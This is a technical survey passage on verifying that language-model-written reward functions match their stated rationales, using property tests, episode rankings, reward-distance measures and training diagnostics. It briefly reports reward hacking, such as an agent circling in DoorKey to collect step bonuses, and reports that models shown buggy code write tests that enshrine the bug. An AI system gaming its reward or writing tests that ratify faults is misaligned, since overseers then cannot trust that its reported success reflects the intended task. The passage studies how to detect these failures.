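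*Interval arithmetic* replaces each input with a range and calculates bounds on the output. For RF-Agent's catch term, both distances are at least 0 and the bonus b is at most 1. Each exponential in the raw score is therefore at least 1, so the score is at most −1.5 and the term at most about 0.0006. The term therefore contributes almost nothing to the reward at any position of the object and hands.

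The limits from interval arithmetic can be far too wide when an input appears more than once in a formula. For the heavier walking robot, whose torques grow with speed, the reward was v + 0.5 − 0.5v². Between 0 and 2 m/s it ranges from 0.5 to 1.0, but interval arithmetic gives −1.5 to 2.5 because v can be 0 in one term and 2 in the other. Splitting the speed range into smaller pieces narrows the limits.

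A *solver* takes the code and the opposite of the claim, both written as logic, and searches for inputs that satisfy both. If it can show that there are none, the claim is proved. Solvers handle sums, comparisons, minimums and if-statements well, so they suit claims such as "closeness to the stacking position has no effect before the grasp". Exponentials are hard for most solvers, but replacing exp(−θ²/0.1) with an unknown between 0 and 1 often keeps enough information for the proof.

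*Beyond Postconditions* (2025) compares verification tools with random testing on 31 bugs in Python programs, using conditions that a language model wrote. The verification tools found up to 14 bugs, and random testing found up to 9. Adding preconditions greatly reduced false alarms, because the tools no longer reported failures on inputs the function was not meant to accept.

A property proved for a formula may not hold when the program runs. Many simulators use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can't distinguish 1 from 1.000000001. At 1 m/s with no torque, the robot therefore earns the same reward at tilts of 1.4 and 1.5 radians, although the formula gives the smaller tilt a higher reward. For this reason, the direction checks above use "greater than or equal" and require a strict difference only once.

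The larger risk is proving the wrong statement. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) points out that nobody can check a formal specification against an intention that exists only in the user's mind. A rationale is written down, but someone still has to translate it into a specification. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists share. Experts had rated it "strong", yet a function that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. A property such as "an upright robot earns at least as much as a leaning one" has the same weakness, since a reward that is always zero satisfies it. Lahiri recommends checking that a specification rejects wrong outputs as well as accepting right ones. For rewards, this means running each test on code with a planted error and discarding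 tests that never fail.

### Having a model write the tests

A language model can save effort by turning the text into properties, but its tests may be less reliable if it sees the code. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that models shown a faulty program often treat the fault as intended and write tests that require it. Similarly, a model that has read "smoothness = distance between the hands" could write a test that smoothness falls as the hands separate, and the code would pass.

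Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, measured how much written rules improve tests. A fixed model wrote tests for small Python functions, either from a list of rules or from a short request with advice to try edge cases. It never took the expected results from the code. Tests written from the rules wrongly rejected none of the correct functions, compared with 33% for tests written without the rules. The rules also worked as a plain paragraph, which let the model find 27 of 30 bugs. Writing one test per rule raised this to 30. A model that planned its tests but didn't have the rules found 2. Haeri and Ghelichi designed most of the tasks around details missing from the request, so the gap is probably larger than in everyday code. A rationale with one checkable claim per aim would give a test writer the same kind of list.

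However, hiding the code completely can make a model catch fewer bugs. When Endres and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write postconditions for 525 known bugs in Java projects, the postconditions caught 47 bugs when GPT-4 could see the faulty code and 35 when it couldn't. Across all the models and prompts they tried, the total was 64. Real comments are often incomplete, and the code helps a model write tests that compile.

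*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a sensible compromise in which an agent first writes properties from the requirements, then reads the code to find inputs that might break those properties and to add more. The paper compares this agent with one that works from the code alone, using the same model, Claude Opus 5, on 25 applications.

| | Requirements first | Code only |
|---|---|---|
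| Tests written | 566 | 1,384 |
| Tests that exposed a bug | 34% | 13% |
| Bugs found | 126 | 113 |
| Bugs the other method missed | 56 | 43 |

A reviewer that didn't know which method had written each test judged that about 95% of the failing tests from either method pointed to a real bug. But the reviewer was also Claude Opus 5, and people checked only 25 of the 169 bugs, so the true share could be lower. The bugs that only the requirements-first agent found were mostly wrong calculations and broken sequences of events, while those that only the code-only agent found were more often crashes on odd inputs. False claims in a reward's rationale resemble the first group, and unmentioned terms can be found only by reading the code, so the order that Shukla and colleagues chose suits both.

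False alarms can be much more common. According to Naziri and colleagues, the agent in an earlier paper, *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), tested 933 Python modules and reported 984 likely bugs. People reviewed 50 of the reports a model had ranked most promising and judged 28 to be real bugs.

Other systems look specifically for documentation that disagrees with code. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why running the code helps. The documentation of a Java function said that its comparison ignored case, but the function was case-sensitive. The comparison took place several calls deeper, out of view, and a model that only read the documentation and the function usually found nothing wrong. One test with "HELLO" and "hell" exposes the error.

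CASCADE writes tests from the documentation and runs them on the code. If a test fails, it has the model write a new function from the same documentation. It reports a mismatch only if the new function passes a test that the old one failed, and fails none that the old one passed. On a balanced set of matching and mismatched functions, the failing tests alone found 59% of the mismatches, and 60% of the reports were correct. Adding the second step raised the share of correct reports to 88% but found only 21% of the mismatches. When only one function in ten had a mismatch, the share of correct reports fell from 88% to 39%. The remaining false alarms on the balanced set occurred because the test and the new function were based on the same wrong assumption about something the documentation left open.

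*METAMON* (2025) works in the opposite direction, first recording what the code does in a set of tests and then having a language model judge whether that behaviour agrees with the documentation. It found 48% of the mismatches, and 72% of its reports were correct. These rates come from a different dataset, so they don't show which system is better. For a reward, the recorded behaviour could be as simple as "1.5 at 1 m/s and 2.5 at 2 m/s", which is much easier to compare with "about 1 m/s" than a formula is.

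*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), an ambitious forerunner, requires three descriptions of a program to agree: the code, the docstring and a formal *annotation*, which states in logic what the function needs and guarantees. Clover runs six checks. In one, a verifier tries to prove that the code satisfies the annotation. In the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one description from another and Clover compares the result with the original. On 60 textbook programs, Clover accepted 75% of the correct versions with one attempt per check and 87% with ten. It accepted none of the 240 deliberately wrong versions. Comparing docstrings was one of the weaker steps because GPT-4 often overlooked omissions and additions.

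Clover would be hard to apply to rewards, because it needs a docstring precise enough to determine the output for every input. "Stay upright and walk at about 1 m/s" fits many reward functions with different weights. A model rebuilding the reward from this text would almost never reproduce the original numbers, so Clover would reject nearly every true rationale. CASCADE's second step could be adapted by rebuilding several rewards from the rationale and checking that they all pass the tests written from it. If any of them fails a test, that test is suspect.

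### Impossible states and vague claims

When testing a reward, most false alarms are likely to come from states that can't occur. Drawing each input separately can produce a robot that runs without torque, or hands whose positions don't match the arm's angles. Naziri and colleagues found that inputs related in this way usually need a purpose-built generator. For a reward, the simulator can serve as that generator. The tester sets the joint angles and speeds, and the simulator computes everything that depends on them.

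The test can also use states recorded during training, which are certain to be physically possible. But a well-trained ant never runs backwards, so its records contain no state in which the heading term rewards the wrong direction. It is better to test constructed states as well, and to note whether training ever reached each counterexample. A claim that fails only in states training never reached still misdescribes the code, though the error may matter less.

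Some inputs can't change independently. The ant's forward speed and its progress towards a target straight ahead measure the same motion, so a physically realistic test has to raise both together. The reversed closeness term then falls, which exposes the error. But the speed term rises by more, so if the code adds the two, the total still rises and a test of the total passes. A claim about a single term therefore needs a test of that term as well as of the total.

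Vague claims have no single property to test, but TiCoder, a system Lahiri describes, offers a practical way to settle them. It looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 developers, the share of correct judgements about generated code rose from 40% to 84%. For "smooth motion", the user could compare the steadily turning joint from the earlier example with the jittering one. Choosing the steady joint rules out a penalty on speed and supports a penalty on changes in speed. If nobody can answer on behalf of the text's author, the claim stays undecided.

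Finally, the test can repeat the error it was meant to find. A model that misreads "about 1 m/s" as "at least 1 m/s" might write the reward term v, then write a test that checks whether speeds below 1 m/s earn less than speeds above it. The test would pass even though the claim is false. Planting errors in the code may not reveal the misreading, because the test still catches errors such as a reversed sign on v. A different model may read the sentence correctly, but a person can check the properties directly if they are listed in plain language. Shukla and colleagues' agent keeps such a list beside its tests, and the one for the walking robot has four lines.

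## Comparing the whole reward with the stated priorities

The corrected walking reward satisfies every claim in its rationale when a tester compares single states, but it can still favour an episode that the rationale rules out. Training maximises the return, which also depends on the episode's length and how heavily later rewards are discounted.

### Returns over whole episodes

The corrected reward is

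r = min(v, 1) + 3·exp(−θ²/0.1) − 0.001·Στ²

and its rationale reads, "Above all stay upright. Faster is better up to 1 m/s. Use little energy." Suppose that standing still takes Στ² = 50 and walking upright at 1 m/s takes 200. A step of standing then earns 2.95 and a step of walking earns 3.80. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps of 0.02 seconds, and a fall ends it. Ignoring the reward during the fall itself, four episodes have these returns:

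| Episode | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk for 1,000 steps | 3,800 | 380 | 76 |
| Stand still for 1,000 steps | 2,950 | 295 | 59 |
| Walk for 40 steps, then fall | 152 | 126 | 66 |
| Fall at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0.95, the robot gets more reward by walking for 0.8 seconds and falling over than by standing still for 20 seconds, which contradicts "above all stay upright". Walking for 30 steps before falling is enough to beat standing still, and raising the upright weight from 3 to 30 only increases this to 70 steps. A penalty for falling helps only if the fall comes soon, because at this γ a penalty 200 steps away is multiplied by 0.000035.

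The discount factor γ is usually part of the training settings, not the reward code, so the same rationale and code can agree under one value of γ and disagree under another. Readers can check a claim about whole episodes only if γ is stated.

Episode length can have an equally large effect. Subtracting 3 from the reward at every step leaves the difference between any two states unchanged, so every test of direction, threshold or relative importance gives the same result as before. But standing now earns −0.05 per step, or −50 over 1,000 steps without discounting, while falling at once, counted as a single step, earns about −3. The new reward therefore favours falling over standing. Walking for the full episode still earns 800, so the problem would mainly affect a robot that hasn't yet learned to walk. At γ = 0.95, standing earns −1 in total, which is again better than falling.

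### A crash, a parked car and a safe arrival

A tester can find problems like these by ranking whole episodes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) does this for published rewards that train self-driving cars. It compares a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, a car that stays parked, and a trip that reaches its destination. Almost anyone would rank the safe arrival first and the crash last.

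Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely and could estimate the returns for nine. Under seven of the nine rewards, the crash earned a higher return than staying parked, usually because rewards for progress accumulate while the penalty for a collision applies once. In the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, each metre travelled earns 1, so the first half of a 1-kilometre trip earns 500. They estimate that the crash and the departure from the lane together subtract about 2. A comment such as "penalises collisions" would still pass a direction test on this code.

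The other two rewards ranked the three outcomes correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash each would accept. They looked for the probability of success, p, at which setting out is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

G(parked) = p·G(arrival) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

One of the two is a reward for crossing an intersection. It gives −0.01 for each 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and 1 for reaching the other side.

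- Staying parked until the 20-second limit takes 100 steps and earns −1.
- Crossing in 4 seconds takes 20 steps and earns −0.2 + 1 = 0.8.
- Crashing halfway takes 10 steps and earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.

Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1), or 0.835. The reward therefore favours setting out even if 16% of attempts end in a crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one collision every 0.11 kilometres.

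The stricter of the two rewards allows about one collision per kilometre, roughly 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. They print a crash return of −515.71 for this reward, but their formula gives about −2,342, which does lead to the risk they report. They also had to assume many of the speeds and distances, but the gaps are so large that moderate changes to these wouldn't alter the conclusion.

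One objection to a heavy crash penalty is that it can teach a car that drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can begin with a better driving policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves. A small penalty may therefore be reasonable early in training, but a rationale that describes that code as putting safety first would still be false.

Knox and colleagues took the correct order of outcomes from what people want, but a tester checking a rationale takes it from the rationale's text. For the walking robot, the safe option is to stand still, and the gamble is a walk that might end in a fall halfway. Without discounting, the returns are 2,950 for standing, 3,800 for the full walk and 1,900 for the walk that ends halfway. The two options break even when the robot completes about 55% of its walks, so walking has the higher expected return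 even if 44% of attempts end in a fall. At γ = 0.95, walking has the higher return even if every attempt ends in a fall, because a fall after 500 steps hardly changes the return. A figure such as 44% is easier to compare with "above all stay upright" than a weight of 3.

### Scoring a ranking

With more than a few episodes, it helps to summarise how far two rankings agree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* for this purpose. (A trajectory is the record of an episode.) A person ranks the trajectories, the reward ranks them by return, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

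σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 when the rankings fully agree and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

Their example is a car with a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky trip that crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9·10 − 0.1·50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings match on the other five of the six pairs, which gives σ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

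The walking robot's table lists its four episodes in the order that the rationale implies. The reward scores 1 at γ = 1 and γ = 0.99, and 0.67 at γ = 0.95, where one pair is reversed. Reversing only the two episodes that end in an early fall would also give 0.67 but would matter much less, so a tester should list the reversed pairs beside the score. A reward that is always zero ties every pair, which makes the coefficient undefined (0/0) and alerts the tester to the problem.

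A rationale rarely ranks every pair of episodes. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) defines the coefficient on a list of pairwise preferences, so the tester can leave out any pair that the text doesn't settle.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid world where an agent needs food and water and can't eat while thirsty. The participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between pairs of reward functions. Given only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when a plot of the two rankings was added. Two participants liked the version without the plot least, mainly because they felt a single number left out too much detail.

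The 65% is discouraging for human review, because the reward functions were simple weighted sums in a 4-by-4 grid. One participant still found it "very hard to just look at the reward function" and predict the result. The 93% is less informative, because the "expert" ranking came from the same task score that later determined which choices were correct. The study therefore shows that people can use a correct ranking, but it doesn't show whether they can produce one.

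It is unclear how many episodes are needed. In the grid world, scores from 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applied the coefficient to a racing game and found that it reliably predicted which rewards would succeed only when the set of preferences was large enough. The paper's full set had 400 preferences, while its design loop collected 10 per round for at most four rounds, probably too few for the coefficient to help much. Collecting preferences from people is slow, but software can generate them from some claims in a rationale. For example, it can apply "stays upright longer, at the same speed and torque" to thousands of pairs of recorded episodes.

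### Writing a second reward from the text

A tester can also give the rationale and the list of available inputs to someone who hasn't seen the code, and ask them to write a reward function that fits the rationale. The tester then compares this *reference reward* with the original. Qian and colleagues impose a similar condition on their system, which writes rewards from a text specification without access to the score later used to evaluate the trained agent.

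Subtracting one reward from the other isn't a good way to compare them. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values but leaves the order of all policies the same. Two rewards can also be numerically very close yet rank policies in opposite orders. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward multiplied by a tiny positive number and the same reward multiplied by a tiny negative number.

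Certain added terms are harmless too. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to the next state s′. Over an episode of T steps, the potentials of the states in between cancel, and the discounted sum of these additions is

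γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first part shrinks towards zero in a long discounted episode. The second part depends only on where the episode starts, so no policy can change it. Potential-based shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added term changes the best policy for at least one combination of reward and environment.

The argument may not hold when episodes can end early. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, note that adding a constant c to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping, with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. But subtracting 3 from the walking robot's reward at every step was harmful, because falling stopped the penalties. For shaping to be safe in such tasks, every final state should have a potential of zero.

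Designers often use "shaping" more loosely than this. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of 19 papers on self-driving included shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes. They studied eight of these 13 closely, and none discussed whether the added terms preserved the best policy. If a comment calls a term "shaping" in Ng's sense, a reader can check that claim against the code. For example, one of the published two-hand rewards gives reward for speed towards the goal and none for speed away from it. Moving an object back and forth at 0.5 m/s therefore adds reward on each approach. A potential-based term would subtract that gain on each retreat.

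### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues designed *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions that ignores scale and shaping. Computing it takes four steps.

1. Choose a set of transitions. Each consists of a state s, an action a and a next state s′.
2. Convert each reward R to a *canonical form*, which removes any shaping:

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

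E averages over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A.
3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over the chosen transitions. ρ is 1 if one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and −1 if the multiple is negative.
4. Convert the correlation to a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

The canonical form works because a potential affects the averages as well as the reward itself. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel.

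In a small example, a robot is either down or up, and γ = 0.5. The rationale is "Stay on your feet." A reader who hasn't seen the code writes reward A, which gives 1 for each step that ends with the robot up. The actual code, B, gives 10 for getting up, −10 for falling and 0 otherwise. A faulty version, C, omits the minus sign, so it also gives 10 for falling.

| Transition | A | B | C | Canonical A | Canonical B | Canonical C |
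|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down → down | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Down → up | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Up → down | 0 | −10 | 10 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| Up → up | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −5 |

B's average reward is 5 when starting from down, −5 from up, and 0 overall. The canonical value for getting up is therefore 10 + 0.5·(−5) − 5 − 0 = 2.5. The same calculation gives the other entries.

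Canonical B is exactly five times canonical A, so ρ = 1 and the distance is 0. The two rewards look different because B is A multiplied by 5, plus shaping with a potential of 10 for being up. Without the canonical form, the correlation between A and B would be 0.71 and the distance 0.38, which would look like a mismatch even though there is none. Between A and C, ρ = 0 and the distance is 0.71. The lost minus sign matters because C rewards the robot for repeatedly falling over and getting up.

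EPIC checks whether the same behaviour is best under two rewards, so a sentence about the code can be false even when the distance is 0. For example, the comment "earns a point for each step on its feet" is false of B, because a robot that stays up earns nothing. Claims in the text about particular terms still need their own tests.

If one policy is trained as well as possible on each of two rewards, the *regret* is the return lost, measured by the first reward, by using the second policy instead of the first. Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance puts an upper limit on this regret, provided that the chosen transitions cover those the two policies make. They also give an example where the distance shows a difference that watching the trained policies could miss. Two rewards for a small grid have the same best route when every move succeeds but different best routes when the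 agent can slip, and the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

### What DARD and STARC change

EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so its averages include physically impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping across a room in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) deals mainly with rewards learned by a neural network, which can return arbitrary values for such transitions. Reward code returns a definite value, but it may be absurd. Suppose the code computes velocity v from two positions 0.02 seconds apart and then takes min(v, 1). Two random positions 5 metres apart give a velocity of 250 or −250 m/s. The cap reduces 250 to 1 but leaves −250 unchanged, so impossible backward jumps dominate the average.

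*DARD* (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) uses a simulator or a learned model of the environment to sample next states, nearly all of which could occur. In a simulated arm task, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward than a second learned reward (0.165 against 0.182, with transitions from random actions), but the policies trained on them scored 33 and 82 respectively. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD works poorly when all nearby transitions earn almost the same reward, as with smooth robot rewards and short time steps. This limitation is serious here because many of the rewards that language models write are of this kind.

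*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes another difference that doesn't affect how rewards rank policies. Suppose a push succeeds half the time. One reward function gives 1 whatever happens, and another gives 2 for success and 0 for failure. Both average 1 for that push, so they rank all policies the same way, but EPIC and DARD can still assign them a positive distance. STARC averages the reward over possible next states and removes shaping, scales the result to a standard size, and then measures the distance.

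Skalse and colleagues proved that the STARC distance between two rewards is 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order, not just when they share the best one. They also proved that the distance bounds regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees low regret and a large one means that some change of policy would cause high regret. These proofs assume finitely many states and actions. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

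A STARC distance estimated from samples can be far from the true distance. In the same kind of arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the reward. The order is right, but a reviewer who saw only the 0.90 would suspect a mismatch. It therefore helps to add random shaping to the reference reward and measure its distance from the original, which shows what estimate to expect on that sample when the true distance is 0.

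All these distances also depend on which transitions the tester samples. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near a false goal in a maze, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. The EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017 with transitions from random movement, 0.00005 with transitions from an expert that never went near the false goal, and 0.397 with a mixture of the two. A policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst rewards in the comparison.

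### Round trips and fair alternatives

A language model can write the reference reward, so the comparison is easy to repeat. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) use a related method in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*. A model describes a piece of code in words and then writes new code from that description alone. Unit tests check whether the new code behaves like the original.

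For rewards, the check should compare rankings of episodes instead of exact values. A tester can have a model rebuild the reward twice, once from the existing rationale and once from a fresh description of the code. If only the reward rebuilt from the fresh description ranks episodes as the original does, the rationale is probably at fault, rather than the model's ability to write rewards.

A round trip can miss an error that the model makes in both directions. If GPT-4o-mini is given the phrase "smoothness penalty" and a list of inputs containing only positions, it may well use the distance between the hands again, and the false description would pass the check. Telling the model to report any claim that the available inputs can't express reduces this risk.

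The reference reward also involves choices that the text leaves open. "Above all stay upright" doesn't determine a weight. Three careful readers might choose 1.5, 3 and 10 for the upright term and keep the rest of the walking reward the same. Their rewards would then rank some pairs of states differently. One such pair is walking upright at 0.8 m/s and walking at 1 m/s with a lean of 0.1 radians, at equal torque. With a weight of 1.5, the leaning walk gets the higher reward, 2.36 compared with 2.30. With a weight of 3 or 10, the upright walk does. All three weights are fair readings of the text, so the original code can rank either state higher without contradicting the rationale.

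The three references agree on other pairs. For example, all of them score an upright walk at 0.5 m/s higher than a lean of 0.6 radians at 1 m/s. Code with an upright weight of 0.3 scores the lean higher, by 1.01 to 0.80, which no fair reading of the rationale supports.

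## What training results say about a mismatch

The tests so far can be run without a trained agent. Training adds evidence of what an agent learns from the reward, though what it learns also depends on the learning algorithm, the length of training and chance. Systems such as RF-Agent already collect a task score and a record of how each reward term changed, so comparing these with the rationale takes little extra work.

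### Reading the record of each term

The original reward for the walking robot was

r = v + 0.5·exp(−θ²/0.1) − 0.001·Στ²

and its rationale read "Above all stay upright, walk at about 1 m/s, use little energy." Suppose training gave these averages per step (the numbers are invented):

| Term | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Upright | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
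| Energy | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.42 |

Two trends in the training results count against the rationale. The speed term equals the robot's speed in metres per second, so its values show that the robot passed 1 m/s and kept getting faster. The upright term fell while the total reward rose, which suggests that the robot gave up balance for speed.

The late upright value of 0.02 is an average, so it could come from a constant lean of 0.57 radians or from a robot that stands straight 4% of the time and bends far over the rest of the time.

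A flat term is harder to interpret. A grasping bonus stays at zero until the agent's exploration leads to a first grasp. A balance term can be flat because the robot balanced well from the start. The contribution of RF-Agent's catch term would also look flat, because the code keeps it close to zero. A reader can distinguish these cases by running the reward function on constructed states. Setting the grasp variable to 1 changes a working grasp bonus, but no position of the object and hands noticeably changes the catch term.

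A large average doesn't prove that a reward term influences training, since a constant bonus can have a large average too. How much the term varies between episodes is a better guide.

A reward term that falls during training can indicate a wrong sign. In the ant reward with the reversed subtraction, `target_closeness_reward` drops from 1 to 0.37 as the ant speeds up from rest to 5 m/s towards its target. A closeness reward that falls while the task score rises is a reason to check the sign. But a trade-off can produce the same pattern, as the robot's upright term shows, so a direction test is needed to check whether the sign is wrong.

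The record is least useful when a term measures the wrong quantity, because its labels come from the code, and in one published reward even the label was wrong. RF-Agent's "smoothness" penalty would appear as a low, steady number, which looks like smooth motion but is only the distance between the hands. To catch this, a tester can log the quantity named in the comment alongside the term. If the hands jerk less and less during training while the penalty stays at 0.003, the penalty is measuring something else.

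### Retraining without one term

A removal test on single states shows whether a term changes which state earns more, but the tester can retrain the agent to see whether the term changes what it learns. The tester trains several policies on the full reward and several on the reward without the term, keeps all other settings the same, and compares the behaviour that the claim describes. Comparing returns would be misleading because removing a term changes their scale.

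Removing the energy term can expose the missing target speed in the reward for the heavier walking robot, whose best speed happened to be 1 m/s. Without that term, the reward for walking upright is v + 0.5, so a well-trained robot would go as fast as it can.

Retraining without a term can also mislead. If a leaning robot soon falls and the fall ends the episode, the robot may learn to stay upright without the upright term, because falling cuts off its reward for speed. Removing the term would then change nothing, although the reward favours an upright posture. Conversely, removing a term that mainly guides early learning can prevent behaviour that the term doesn't reward. Without a reward for approaching the cube, an arm may never touch it and so never learn to lift it.

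Chance differences between runs limit what a tester can detect. In RF-Agent's main experiment, the ant's speed had a standard deviation of 0.90 across five runs. With five runs with a term and five without it, removing the term would have to change the average speed by about 1.3 m/s to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Testing five terms this way takes 30 runs, five with the full reward and five with each term removed. At the search's average of about 7 minutes per reward, that is under 4 hours for the ant, but it could take days on a slower task.

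### High scores beside false comments

A high score is weak evidence for a rationale, as RF-Agent's results show. Gao and colleagues averaged each retraining run's best checkpoint score. With GPT-4o-mini writing the rewards, RF-Agent's reward for turning an object in a robot hand scored about twice as high as one written by human experts. On a scale where 0 is training directly on the task score and 1 is training on the experts' rewards, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 over seven tasks with GPT-4o-mini and 2.68 with GPT-4o.

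The printed ant rewards come from RF-Agent and its two rivals. Ants trained by these three systems averaged between 4.87 and 7.10, while ants trained directly on the task score averaged 0.14. So whichever system wrote the reward with the reversed closeness term, its ants probably ran more than 30 times as fast as those without a shaped reward, provided the printed reward is the one behind the average. The same holds for the reward that can favour running backwards. Training can still work in these cases because only the total reward has to favour the right behaviour, and a strong speed term can outweigh a reversed one.

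A high score is weaker evidence that a rationale is true when rewards with false rationales often score well too. Suppose 90% of rewards with a true rationale get a high score, and 80% of those with a false one do. A reader who gave a rationale a 50% chance of being true should then raise that to only about 53% after seeing a high score.

Watching a policy's behaviour can also mislead people about what its reward encodes, because the policy may do what the text describes by coincidence. Qian and colleagues trained agents to collect supplies in a simulated rescue, with the instruction to deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another. Following that order requires knowing what the agent delivered last, and the ordinary reward functions in the experiment had no access to this information. Even so, 12.5% of the policies trained on them followed the order perfectly, as did one of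 the five policies trained with no reward for the order at all.

### Diagnosing rewards that fail

Training results are more informative when something goes wrong. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, treat a generated reward as a program to debug. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote reward functions for nine tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where an agent must, for instance, fetch a key and open a door. It also wrote them for four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where an arm reaches for a target or a simulated body runs or hops. Each function could store a record of events within an episode, so it could give a bonus only once. The researchers recommended one-time bonuses in the prompt and warned against continuous ones.

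A standard algorithm, PPO, first trained an agent for a short probe of 500 episodes in MiniGrid or 200 in MuJoCo. If the agent succeeded in fewer than 95% of MiniGrid episodes, software applied three rules to the result:

- Mean reward above 0.5 with success below 20% suggests *reward hacking*, where the agent collects reward without doing the task.
- Mean reward below 0.1 with success below 10% suggests that the bonuses are too weak.
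- Success that has stalled between 10% and 70% after more than 1,000 episodes suggests a plateau.

The model then received its code, the results and any warnings, and revised the reward up to three times. Full training on the final version took 3,000 episodes in MiniGrid.

One reward for DoorKey-8×8, a task with a key, a locked door and a goal, gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, collected a high reward and succeeded in only about 5% of episodes, because circling can earn more than solving the task. Suppose 80% of its steps are forward. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, circling through a long episode earns up to 0.8·0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 1.6. Solving the task in 40 steps earns about 0.53 from forward steps and at most 0.67 from the goal, or 1.20 in total, ignoring any bonuses for the key and door.

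Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*. The reward is bad, but the comment describing it may still be accurate. "Adds a bonus for each step forward" would be accurate. "Adds a small bonus to help exploration" would be more doubtful, because the bonus is small at each step but outweighs the goal over an episode. The diagnostic rule detects the failure in both cases but doesn't show whether the comment was accurate.

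Wang and colleagues varied the feedback to see what the diagnosis contributed. The table shows success rates averaged over ten seeds. KeyCorridor is a harder task that also involves a key.

| How the reward was made | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Task's own reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One attempt by the model | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised with success rate and mean reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
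| Same, plus a fixed list of failure types | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Same, plus the diagnosis of this reward | 97.6% | 86.7% |

Giving the model the numbers alone helped little, so it seems to need some information about what can go wrong. The evidence that it needs a diagnosis of the particular reward is weaker. On DoorKey-8×8, nine of the ten runs with the fixed list averaged about 97% success, almost the same as with the full diagnosis, while the other run reached only 1%.

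A later comparison in the same paper is less favourable to diagnosis. Another method tried two candidate rewards, picked the better one and revised it twice using only the numbers. Both methods had a budget of four model calls and 4,500 episodes. The other method reached 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, against 94.6% and 46.5% for diagnosis in this experiment, but neither difference was statistically clear. Trying several rewards and keeping the best can therefore work about as well as diagnosing why one failed.

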